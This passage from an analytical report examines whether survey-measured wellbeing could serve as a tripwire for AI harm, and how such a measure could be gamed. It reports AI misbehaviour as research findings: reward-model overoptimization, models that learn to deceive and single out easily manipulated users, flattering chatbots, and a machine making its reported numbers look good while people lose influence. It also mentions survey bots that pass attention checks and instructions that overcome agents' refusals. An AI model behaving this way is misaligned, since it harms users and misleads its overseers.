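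**Staggered release by region.** If a company released a system in some regions months before others, investigators could compare whole communities. The comparison would include effects on people who lived in a region with the system but never used it. The Facebook study had this advantage, because at first students could connect only with others at their own college. AI's effects would cross borders more easily. A translator in a region without the system could still lose work to someone who had it, and the comparison would then understate the harm. Regions would also have to get the system in random order, or a critic could repeat Eckles's objection about elite universities. And the comparison ends when the last region gets access, so it can't detect a harm that takes ten years to develop.

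When AI is already everywhere, investigators can still compare people it affects more with people it affects less, such as translators and plumbers. They can do this with existing surveys and without cooperation from companies. If satisfaction fell among translators and not among plumbers, AI would be a plausible cause. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and the comparison misses any harm common to both. Some researchers look for differences in exposure that people did not choose. The study of 30 European countries used local internet speed, and found a clearly negative effect of internet use that a simple comparison of users had missed. The effect was strong for the youngest adults and close to zero for people in middle age. The method assumes that internet speed affects wellbeing only through internet use, which is doubtful if the places that get faster connections are also changing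 in other ways.

All three designs can reveal a harm that never shows up as a fall in the average, because they compare groups with each other. They would still work in the example where cheaper food hid most of the damage. They are all weak at detecting harm that reaches everyone at about the same time, which is the kind a world average detects best.

### Does a tripwire need to know the cause?

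One could argue that the cause of a fall doesn't matter, because people are worse off either way and a government that waits for proof may wait a very long time. Facebook has been open to the public for twenty years, and researchers still disagree about how social media affects teenagers. Australia raised the minimum age for ten platforms from 13 to 16 anyway in December 2025, and Denmark, France and Spain are planning similar rules.

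Joshanloo takes the opposite view in the panel's survey, writing that new restrictions on AI, beyond existing rules on privacy and security, need clear evidence of harm. Halting AI would not end a war or a recession, and it could make things worse if AI was helping people through one. But even among the 17 panel members who took no side on whether AI had improved wellbeing, seven agreed that strong regulation was critical and three disagreed.

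How sure a government needs to be depends on what it is about to do. Let *q* be the probability that AI caused the fall, *B* the harm that a response would prevent if it did, and *C* the cost of the response. Acting is worthwhile if

$$qB > C$$

Suppose a review would do 1% as much harm as it could help prevent, and a long halt would do 40% as much. The review is worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that AI is to blame, but the halt is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40%.

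A fall in the average is only weak evidence about *q*. Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance of a fall this large from war, disease or recession, and a 1% chance of one from AI. After such a fall, the odds are five to one that AI is not the cause, so *q* is about 17%. That easily justifies a review, but not a halt. Now suppose the review finds that the fall is concentrated in the occupations and places that use AI most, and that this pattern is five times as likely if AI is responsible as if it is not. The odds become even, so *q* rises to 50%, which justifies a halt too.

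These numbers are invented, and people would argue about all of them. An AI company would put the chance of harm from AI far below 1%, and its critics would put it far above. But the calculation supports a compromise in which a large fall is enough to start an investigation, while expensive restrictions need some evidence that AI is involved, even if it is far from proof. A pandemic or a major war would lower *q* because it offers another explanation, but the investigation should still go ahead, since AI could be doing harm at the same time.

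Requiring proof that AI caused a fall before any response would also give companies a reason to release their models everywhere on the same day. Investigators would then have no comparison group, so such a company would be harder to hold responsible than one that had released its model gradually.

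## What happens when companies, governments or AI systems are judged by the measure?

Releasing a model everywhere on the same day makes people's survey answers harder to interpret, but doesn't change them. Once a costly halt depends on the world average, companies and governments also have a reason to change the answers, which they could sometimes do without improving anyone's life.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. This is Goodhart's law, usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell stated a broader law that the more heavily people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort whatever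 it is supposed to monitor.

Campbell gave the example of American police forces under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other burglaries, including some he probably hadn't committed. This distorted the crime figures and made the sentences less fair. A government judged on happiness might likewise spend money on cheerful advertising when the money would do more good in mental health care.

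### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart happens when someone picks the option with the best score and gets some luck along with it. Suppose a company tries many versions of a chatbot and keeps the one whose users report the largest gain in life satisfaction. The reported gain *M* is the true gain *W* plus an independent error *e*. If both are normally distributed around zero, then a version that scores *m* has an expected true gain of

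$$E[W \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_W^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, m$$

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a version chosen because it scores 3 has an expected true gain of 1.5. The company can't avoid this shortfall, but it can allow for it, and the version with the highest score is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI, calls this the easiest form of the problem to beat.

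In extremal Goodhart, the link between score and wellbeing holds in ordinary conditions but fails outside them. People who rate their lives 9 today mostly have friends, decent health and enough money. Raising a whole country's average to 9.5 would probably take something that hardly anyone has now, such as a new drug or an endlessly flattering companion, and a rating of 9 might then no longer indicate friends, health or money. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

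El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from pursuing a higher score on a measure depends on how common very large errors in the measure are. If they are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from error, and raising the score further becomes useless or even harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that depend on the thing being measured. Such errors are more realistic for wellbeing, since people may become more afraid to complain as their lives get worse.

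Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the score by changing something that affects it other than wellbeing. Good lives put people in a good mood, and a good mood slightly raises the wellbeing they report. A government could therefore raise its score slightly by scheduling interviews on a public holiday, without improving people's lives.

In adversarial Goodhart, people manipulate a measure to serve their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. Frey and Stutzer (2011) argue in *The use of happiness research for public policy* that if unhappy regions received more public money, their residents would have a reason to exaggerate their unhappiness. Such manipulation is the main worry for a tripwire, because the companies it would restrict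 have a strong reason to influence the result.

### Official figures under pressure

Governments have distorted figures that are much easier to check than happiness. Between 2007 and 2013, Argentina's government fired technical staff at INDEC, the national statistics office, filled the office with political allies, and fined independent forecasters and threatened them with prosecution, according to Fortune's *Argentina's 5 straight months of surging inflation undercount the severity, economists say* (2026).

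Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, estimated how wrong Argentina's official inflation figures were. From October 2007 to March 2011, software recorded prices every day from the website of the country's largest supermarket. These prices rose by an average of 20.14% a year, while the official figure for the same categories of goods was 8.38%. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the same method gave averages close to the official ones (3.00% against 3.19% in Chile), so the use of online prices can't explain the gap in Argentina.

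Argentina's official inflation rate still rose and fell with the online one. Both slowed during the 2009 recession, and taking a third of the online inflation rate best reproduced the official index. A tripwire based only on changes would be vulnerable to this kind of distortion. If a government shrank the movements in its wellbeing figures to a third of their true size, a fall of 0.5 points would appear as 0.17, too small to set off the example trigger.

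The damage lasted a long time. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2013) censured Argentina over its inflation and GDP data and lifted the censure more than three years later (IMF, 2016). In February 2026 the head of INDEC, Argentina's statistics agency, resigned, and within hours the government shelved a new method of measuring inflation, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026). The government denied interfering, but its denial is harder to believe because Argentina has faked its figures before.

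Nobody has to invent data to get the desired result. The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries on their business regulations, and governments cared about it a great deal. India's prime minister campaigned on his country's rise in the ranking, and the Bank tied $15 billion of loans to it, as Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal* explains. In October 2017, while the Bank was trying to raise more capital from its member countries, its staff approved a final report in which China fell from 78th place to 85th. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, lawyers whom the Bank hired to investigate, describe the next few days:

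1. The president's aides asked what would happen if Hong Kong's data counted as part of China's. China would have risen to 70th, but the Bank's chief executive rejected the idea for political reasons.
2. Managers considered using only the better of the results for Beijing and Shanghai, but that rule would also have helped other countries.
3. A small group then searched for data points that were open to reasonable question, and changed three of them. China's score rose by nearly a point, which put it back in 78th place.

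The Bank's internal auditors interviewed 15 staff, nine of whom reported direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data. Kristalina Georgieva, the chief executive at the time, denied telling anyone to change the data. The Bank discontinued the report in 2021.

A global wellbeing average would leave at least as much room for judgement. Somebody has to decide how to adjust for China's switch to web interviews, what to do about a missing year, and which dangerous areas to leave out. Each question has several defensible answers, and an analyst who chose among them after seeing how close the average was to the threshold could decide the outcome without falsifying any data.

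### How to raise the score without improving lives

Frey and Stutzer warned that governments would manipulate a happiness index if voters judged them by it. They cite Britain in the 1980s, where the official unemployment figure came to depend on how many people claimed benefits. When the government restricted access to benefits, the official figure automatically fell. All but one of the many changes that affected the figure lowered it.

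*Political economy of happiness* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) lists ways to do the same with a survey. The table combines most of that list with effects from earlier sections and some illustrative numbers.

| Lever | How someone could use it | Possible effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Question order | Move political questions so that they come after the ladder | About +0.6 in the American survey of 2009 |
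| Wording | Replace the ladder with a plain question about life satisfaction | +0.3 to +1.0 |
| Timing | Interview in spring or on Valentine's Day | Probably small, but in the right direction |
| Population | Leave out prisoners, immigrants or people with mental illness | +0.1 if they are 5% of people and score 2 points lower than the rest |
| Non-response | Chase only the people who are likely to be content | +0.1 if the share of lonely people in the sample drops from 20% to 15%, and they score 2 points lower |
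| Outliers | Discard every answer of 0 as not serious | +0.16 if 3% of people answer 0 and the average is 5.3 |

A government could give a respectable reason for each of these, and two or three of the smaller ones together could hide a fall of 0.2 points. If that doesn't hide enough, the government can promote a new index and call it an improvement. Frey and Gallus add that outright fraud would be hard to detect, because nobody can check a subjective answer against the facts.

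Governments have fewer ways to influence Gallup's survey than their own surveys, which is a good reason to use an outside pollster. But a government can still refuse to let interviewers in, keep them out of unhappy regions or frighten people into giving cheerful answers. An AI company has even less direct control, although it could pay for a rival survey or lobby over how to weight countries.

Respondents can also game the measure themselves, apart from the possibility that software answers for them. Frey and Gallus suggest that left-wing people under a right-wing government would be reluctant to help it by saying they were happy. Campbell expected political groups to campaign for particular survey answers, much as they campaign for votes. With a world average of 5.3, fewer than 4% of typical respondents could lower it by 0.2 by switching to 0 in protest against AI. Organising that worldwide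 for two years would be very difficult, but it might be feasible in a single country where AI had become a party-political issue. A sudden increase in zeros would at least be easy to notice.

### Training machines to make people happy

An AI system that learns by maximising a score could find ways of raising it that no official would think of. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed teaching simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of far more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected in an exchange quoted by Hibbard (2003) that a euphoria drug would satisfy this goal, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy expressions. He also argued that the machine would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to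 do such things.

In Yudkowsky's later version of the objection, the machine fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* points out that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a smiley face from a human one, so a machine able to take over the galaxy would hardly confuse them. That is a fair criticism of the example, but the problem remains because a machine could know the difference and still make whatever earned the most reward.

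By 2008 the goal in Hibbard's proposal had become people's "long-term life satisfaction", which is very close to what wellbeing surveys measure. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) concedes that an AI with this goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. This problem is harder to answer than the smiley-face one, because the people would be real and their survey answers could be sincere.

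The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a more ordinary route to a similar result in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works by trying things and keeping what scores well, so it is best at goals that people can measure. Christiano contrasts improving someone's reported life satisfaction with helping them live a good life, and reducing reported crimes with preventing crime. As AI improves, the measurable goal in each pair becomes easier to achieve, and progress on the goal people care about may lag behind. People can correct the measures when they notice something going wrong, but noticing becomes harder as the systems get better at producing good numbers. Companies and governments could report steady progress while people lost their influence over where society was heading. A wellbeing tripwire would not go off in this scenario, because reported satisfaction would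 be rising.

### What happens when AI learns from approval

Laboratory experiments have produced a small version of this. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which is a program that has learned to predict which answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), one large reward model stood in for people's real preferences, and researchers trained other reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers for an imitation's score. The real score rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's score kept climbing. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one that the imitation liked best, the real score followed the curve

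$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is a measure of how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's usual ones, α is the initial benefit and β is how quickly the benefit wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the real score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, and is back to zero when *d* is 5. Larger reward models and more training data allowed more optimisation before the score fell.

The paper uses answer length to illustrate one possible cause. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and the language model then writes longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, the models of 2022 were unlikely to be capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and its results might not hold for models that were. Today's models are far more capable, so the smooth curve may understate the risk.

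When Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of the models learned to deceive or manipulate the users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to pick them out and behaved normally with almost everyone else. Harm of this kind would be hard to find in average wellbeing, because if 2% of people lost 2 points each, the mean would fall by only 0.04.

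A milder case involved a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small share of users had looked good, and OpenAI released the update.

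OpenAI could fix the flattery quickly because it was so blatant that users complained. People may not object to subtler flattery. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they still rated its answers more highly. A company that optimised for users' satisfaction could therefore damage their relationships while its satisfaction scores rose.

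### Changing what people want or expect

A system could also change the standard by which people judge their lives. In the earlier model of the ladder, a person with a latent wellbeing of 50, whose worst and best imaginable lives are at 20 and 80, gives a score of 5. If their wellbeing drops to 48.8, the score should fall to 4.8. But if a chatbot also persuades them to expect a little less from life, so that the best life they can imagine drops to 77.6, the score is

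$$10 \times \frac{48.8 - 20}{77.6 - 20} = 5$$

so the survey would not detect the fall. The chatbot would need to lower the person's idea of the best life by only 4% of the distance between the two ends of the scale. It wouldn't need to mention surveys, either. A system trained to keep people satisfied could learn that people with modest hopes complain less.

Asking people to rate the past as well, as Prati and Senik recommend, would help in this case. On the new scale, this person would rate last year about 5.2 and the present 5, which reveals the fall. Rating the past wouldn't help if the chatbot changed what the person wanted so much that they really felt no loss. That would be an adaptive preference of the kind that worried Elster and Sen, but produced by a company.

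But changing what somebody wants isn't always wrong. A good therapist may help a patient give up a hopeless ambition, and the patient may be grateful. It seems to matter whether the person understands what is happening and would have agreed to it beforehand, which is roughly why Sumner required people's judgements about their own lives to be informed and free from manipulation. A score out of 10 doesn't show whether the person understood or would have agreed.

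### Is a tripwire a target?

The natural reply is that a tripwire isn't a target, because nobody is rewarded for raising the average from 5.3 to 5.4 and no company has to train its models on the result. Frey and Stutzer themselves see no reason to expect strategic answers as long as the data aren't linked to a specific policy goal. On this view, the survey can stay as trustworthy as it is today because in most years it has no consequences.

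The reply is right about most years. Suppose an alarm in one country would cost a company $10 billion, the standard error of the national average is 0.1, and the company can find some way to push the measured average up by 0.1. The push is worth

$$V = L \times (P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}})$$

where *L* is the cost of an alarm and the two probabilities are the chance of an alarm before and after the push.

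| True average compared with the threshold | Chance of an alarm | Chance after the push | Value of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 above | 0.00003% | almost 0 | about $3,000 |
| 0.3 above | 0.13% | 0.003% | $13 million |
| 0.1 above | 16% | 2% | $1.4 billion |
| At the threshold | 50% | 16% | $3.4 billion |
| 0.1 below | 84% | 50% | $3.4 billion |
| 0.5 below | almost 100% | 99.997% | about $300,000 |

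If the company instead earned a fixed reward for every tenth of a point, the push would be worth the same in every row of the table. With a tripwire, the pressure is negligible until the score gets close to the threshold, then becomes enormous just when the score most needs to be accurate. The pressure would start earlier than the table shows, because companies would also be unsure how people's lives would change before the next survey.

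Frey and Gallus describe the same pattern in politics. A government has a strong incentive to improve its happiness figures if it fears defeat, but no need to if it is confident of re-election.

Argentina has used an economic measure as a trigger for payments. After defaulting on its debts in 2001, it gave creditors securities that paid out only if GDP met certain conditions, including growth of at least about 3% in the year. In 2014 it changed the base year for its GDP figures from 1993 to 2004 and concluded that it owed nothing for 2013, as Fountain Court Chambers explains. Hedge funds alleged that Argentina had made the change to avoid paying. Argentina's lawyers replied that the 1993 measure was obsolete, according to the Buenos Aires Times.

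In *Palladian Partners v Argentina* (2023), a High Court judge in London ruled in favour of investors who were claiming about €1.33 billion. Mondaq's *High Court rules against Republic of Argentina in GDP-linked sovereign bond claim* notes that the decision depended on the terms of the GDP-linked securities, so the judge did not find that Argentina had manipulated its figures. In a separate case, an American judge rejected a claim for $650 million, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that acted for Argentina. Updating a base year is routine work for a statistics office, but it led to years of litigation because a payment depended on the result. Any change to a wellbeing survey could be disputed in the same way if the measure were close to the threshold.

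A tripwire could also lead companies to create targets of their own. A company worried about an alarm would want to know early how its users were doing, so it might start asking them in its app to rate their lives. Once it had those ratings every day, an obvious next step would be to train its models to raise them. This would produce the outcome Hibbard and Christiano feared, even though no government had asked for it.

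A single company has less reason to go this far when the measure is a world average. If its users made up a tenth of the world's adults, it would have to raise their answers by half a point to lift the average by 0.05, and its competitors would benefit just as much. The incentive is stronger in a country where most people use the same system, so national triggers would be more tempting to manipulate than a world average, though also more sensitive.

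Before a tripwire takes effect, governments and companies that want to avoid an alarm have the opposite incentive. They would prefer people to look unhappy while the baseline is being measured, because a lower baseline means a lower threshold. Campbell mentions rumours that staff in American education programmes did something similar, giving the first test in a way that kept scores low so that pupils would appear to improve more. Setting the baseline from surveys done before anyone proposed the tripwire would largely prevent this.

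The pressure also depends on how much an alarm would cost the company. If an alarm led only to a $50 million review, the same push at the threshold would be worth $17 million instead of $3.4 billion, and the company might decide not to risk getting caught.

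## Can the surveys be trusted once AI can answer them?

AI could distort a wellbeing survey even if no company or government wanted to influence the tripwire. Many online surveys pay people a dollar or two to take part, and software can now answer in their place. Honest respondents may also ask a chatbot for help, and polling companies may use AI to conduct interviews or to guess what people would have said.

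### Software that takes surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes online surveys while posing as a person. Each invented respondent had an age, income, education and home state. A language model answered in character, using a record of its earlier answers to stay consistent. Westwood tested the program with 300 of these respondents on 20 attention checks, which researchers use to catch bots and careless people. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Completing a typical survey cost about $0.05, and a standard survey pays about $1.50.

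Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 false answers would have been enough to put the other candidate ahead in each of seven close national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, which had about 1,600 respondents each. A wellbeing average is harder to change. If 52 answers in a poll of that size were each two points too high, the ladder average would rise by only about 0.06.

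The program did not have to get into a real survey panel, though. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than joining a panel, building up a believable history and taking part repeatedly without anyone noticing. They also point out that Westwood withheld some of the code. One of them works for Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online studies, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, but their distinction is sensible.

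Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide the best figures so far in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave the same survey to 211 people in person, to a range of AI agents, and to respondents on seven online platforms. They picked out five tests that people rarely failed but ordinary AI agents often did. Only 2.4% of the people surveyed in person failed at least one of the five. On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

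Those rates only approximate the share of bots, because people who look up answers or paste in text can also fail, and some bots could have passed. One agent, whose designer had seen the tests in advance, evaded them every time, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That would deter anyone doing it for the money, but not someone who wanted to sway the survey's result.

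Fraud by people may still be the larger problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in survey accounts and evidence that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English. But suspect responses can quickly overwhelm a survey with an open link. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that collected 32 responses in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the total rose to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them.

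### What a few false answers do to an average

If a share *f* of the answers are false, the survey reports

$$M = (1-f)W + fA$$

where *W* is the average among real people and *A* is the average of the false answers. Suppose 5% of answers are false and they average two points too high. If real people average 6.0, the survey reports 0.95 × 6.0 + 0.05 × 8.0 = 6.1, so the mean rises by 0.1.

A constant 5% share of false answers would do little harm to a tripwire, because it would raise the baseline too, but a changing share would distort the trend. If false answers grew from nothing to 5% while real wellbeing fell from 6.0 to 5.8, the survey average would be 5.9, hiding half of the fall. The survey could also show a fall when real wellbeing hadn't changed. If bots were suddenly removed from a panel where they had given 10% of the answers, its average would drop by 0.2, enough to set off the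 example trigger in a country that relied on that panel.

The two-point figure is only an assumption, but there are reasons to expect false answers to be too high. Bogus respondents tend to choose positive answers such as "yes" or "approve", according to a *Q&A* from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The people invented by Westwood's program also averaged 6.1 for agreeableness and 6.2 for conscientiousness on a personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 7. A model that gives such flattering answers about personality may well do the same for life satisfaction. Gallup's questions about yesterday could be distorted differently, since someone who says yes to everything reports both enjoyment and worry.

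Pew Research Center (2026) found that removing suspicious answers reduced error on most measures. However, one method, matching respondents to voter records, slightly increased error because it mostly removed genuine people, such as those who had declined to give a name or address. Westwood warns that harder puzzles could also screen out genuine people, especially those with less education or a different first language, who may be less satisfied with their lives than the people who remain.

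### Real people who ask a chatbot

Many genuine respondents already use AI to answer open-ended questions. Westwood cites *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), in which 34.3% of a 2024 Prolific sample said they had done so. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may have had innocent reasons, so the 45% figure is a rough guide to AI use at best.

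The ladder is less vulnerable than these figures suggest. Choosing a number from 0 to 10 takes a few seconds, less time than asking a chatbot to do it. The risk is greater if someone gives the whole questionnaire to an AI agent, which then answers the ladder question too. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three commercial web-browsing agents and found that they sometimes refused because surveys ask for personal opinions. Westwood's program shows that a short set of instructions can overcome such refusals.

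Chatbot use would distort the answers to any follow-up questions investigators might ask after an alarm more than it would distort the survey ratings. If people's wellbeing fell and a review panel asked them to explain why in their own words, a third of them might answer with help from AI. That would be especially awkward if the panel was trying to find out whether AI had caused the fall.

### Interviews conducted by AI

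A polling company could also keep its human respondents and replace the interviewer with an AI voice. This would be cheaper, and every respondent would hear the questions in the same tone. But it could change the answers. If people felt less embarrassed talking to a machine than to a person, they might give lower and more honest scores, as they tend to in web surveys.

Like a switch to web interviews, this could cause a false alarm. Some people might react the other way, for example by sounding cheerful because they feared that a company was recording and analysing their voice. Unlike an ordinary change of method, the switch to AI might never be finished, because each update could slightly change the interviewer's voice or manner. A pollster would therefore have to compare AI and human interviews again after each update.

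### Simulated respondents

Some companies have stopped surveying people and instead describe a person to a language model, such as a 40-year-old nurse in Lima, and ask how that person would answer. The appeal is mostly the price. A ten-minute survey of 1,000 people can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. At Westwood's five cents each, 1,000 simulated responses would cost $50. Simulation could also fill gaps in countries that interviewers can't reach.

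Gallup is testing AI-simulated survey answers with a company called Simile, using long interviews with about 1,000 members of its American panel. Marlar and Ritter promise in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that simulated answers will not go into Gallup's published estimates. That is reassuring for a tripwire based on the World Poll, but other organisations may be less strict.

Simulated answers can help researchers choose questions. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, had a model predict how people in the Baltimore area would answer 22 new questions. They registered the predictions before anyone was interviewed, so the model could not have memorised the results. The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Its typical error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, which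 is small enough to spot a question that nearly everyone would answer the same way. On the ladder, though, an error of that size would be 0.6 points, three times the example trigger.

The results for wellbeing itself are worse. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models detailed descriptions of 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction. The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a statistical regression. The regression had the advantage of having learned from other people's answers to the same survey. But the models made their largest errors for the least satisfied people, which is a serious flaw in a tool meant to detect harm.

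The models also made countries look too similar. After adjustment for factors such as income and health, actual satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models predicted differences mostly within half a point. They missed the unusually high satisfaction of people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and made Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe look only slightly worse than average.

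Newer models still have part of this problem. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six of them on 93,901 people in 66 countries. All six correctly predicted that richer people would be more satisfied, though they exaggerated the difference. But among people with similar incomes, their predictions varied 24% to 60% less than the real answers. Some of this is unavoidable, because best guesses about people always vary less than the people themselves. The reduced variation would still mislead anyone who counted the guesses as answers. If a country's average is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.2, about a quarter of people answer 4 or lower. With a standard deviation of 0.9, only about one in twenty do, so most of the dissatisfied people would be missing from the data.

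Loneliness is hard to simulate too. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) compared simulated answers with a 2022 survey in four European countries. Only one model, DeepSeek, matched the survey in all four on whether the older or younger age group was lonelier.

### When something new happens

A tripwire depends on measuring how people's lives change, and models are worse at tracking such changes than at describing a country in a typical year. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four models' answers about cultural values in 40 countries with two decades of surveys. When the question named the country but no year, the answers resembled surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Adding the latest survey's year to the question made almost no difference.

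In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45% to 68% of the change. They did much worse in the six countries that had clearly reversed direction, where the four models reproduced the reversal in only 4 of 24 cases. Values usually change more slowly than wellbeing, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the tripwire has to catch a sudden fall in wellbeing after years of slow improvement, which is also a reversal.

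The basic problem is that a model learns how people answer from text written before the event. After an ordinary recession, it can draw on answers from earlier recessions. If AI changed people's lives in a way that had never happened before, there would be no earlier answers to learn from, and the model would have to rely on what commentators expected. Such expectations can be very wrong. Published life evaluations hardly moved during the pandemic, though most people would probably have predicted a collapse.

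Giving the model recent news may not solve this. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that simulated Americans came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, which pollsters measure constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, the simulations were off by up to 12.8 points, and giving the model live news did not help. The three work for or with a survey company that would lose business to simulation, but their result fits the other results. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) also describes predicting how people's answers change over time as an unsolved task.

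Suppose Gallup could not survey China one year and someone filled the gap with simulated answers that showed no change. If wellbeing had fallen by 0.23 points everywhere, the measured world average would drop by only 0.19, because China has about a sixth of the weight, and the example tripwire would not go off. Measuring the change only in the other countries would give the right answer in this case, and would at least make the missing data obvious.

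### Safer surveys cost more

How easily AI-generated answers can get into a survey depends mainly on who chooses the respondents. One person can run many accounts if anyone can sign up, but when the pollster picks homes or phone numbers at random, a cheater can't take part unless chosen.

| How the survey reaches people | How AI could affect the answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to randomly chosen homes | Very little, unless the interviewer invents answers | Slow and expensive |
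| Calls to random phone numbers | Software could answer a call, but can't volunteer for one | Few people pick up |
| Web panel recruited by post | Members could use a chatbot, but each has one account | Expensive, and few people join |
| Open web panel | One person could run many false accounts | Doubtful quality |

Pew Research Center recruits its panel by writing to random American addresses, and has compared what a cheat could earn there and on open web panels. Five false accounts on open panels, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, would earn $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's panel take fewer than two surveys a month, at an average of $11 each, so a cheat there would earn at most $22 a month.

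Random selection doesn't guarantee a good sample, however. Once refusals and dropouts are counted, only about 3% of the people Pew Research Center tries to recruit answer a given survey. In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that pollsters should stop treating random selection as proof of accuracy. They work for a company that sells both kinds of survey, but low response is a real weakness. Open panels can also be inaccurate when humans answer them, and Pew warns that they have produced badly wrong results for young adults, the group whose wellbeing has fallen most in several English-speaking countries.

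Falling response rates also push pollsters towards the riskier methods, because each completed interview takes more calls and letters. The pressure is greatest in rich countries, where people rarely answer the phone and AI is already in wide use. Gallup's home visits in poorer countries are much safer from AI. China is the biggest exception, because its respondents come from volunteer web panels. If 5% of China's responses were false and two points too high, its average would rise by 0.1 but the world average by less than 0.02, so false responses there would distort a national trigger far more than a global one.

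## Which dangers from AI would not show up in wellbeing data?

Even a perfect survey, with honest answers from randomly chosen people, could measure only how their lives are going now. Some of the worst dangers from AI might barely affect people's lives until it was too late to prevent them.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers distinguish leading indicators, which change before a harm happens, from lagging ones, which change afterwards. In a chemical plant, the share of safety valves that pass inspection is a leading indicator, while the number of injuries is a lagging one. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, recommends using one of each for every critical safeguard. It warns that discovering a weakness through a major accident is "too late and too costly".

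BP mainly used injury rates to judge the risk of major accidents at its American refineries. Those rates had been improving before March 2005, when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that relying on injury rates had given the company a false sense of confidence. Most injuries came from accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, which have different causes from explosions. A rising wellbeing average could mislead governments in the same way if they took it as a sign that AI was under control.

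Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the harm. *Thinking about process safety* (Hopkins, 2009) considers the natural definition, in which lagging indicators measure harm directly and leading ones measure its precursors, but notes that even the BP panel didn't follow it consistently. Wellbeing fell before the uprisings in Egypt and Tunisia, so it could have served as a leading indicator of unrest. It is a lagging indicator of unemployment, because people have usually lost their jobs before their reported wellbeing drops very far.

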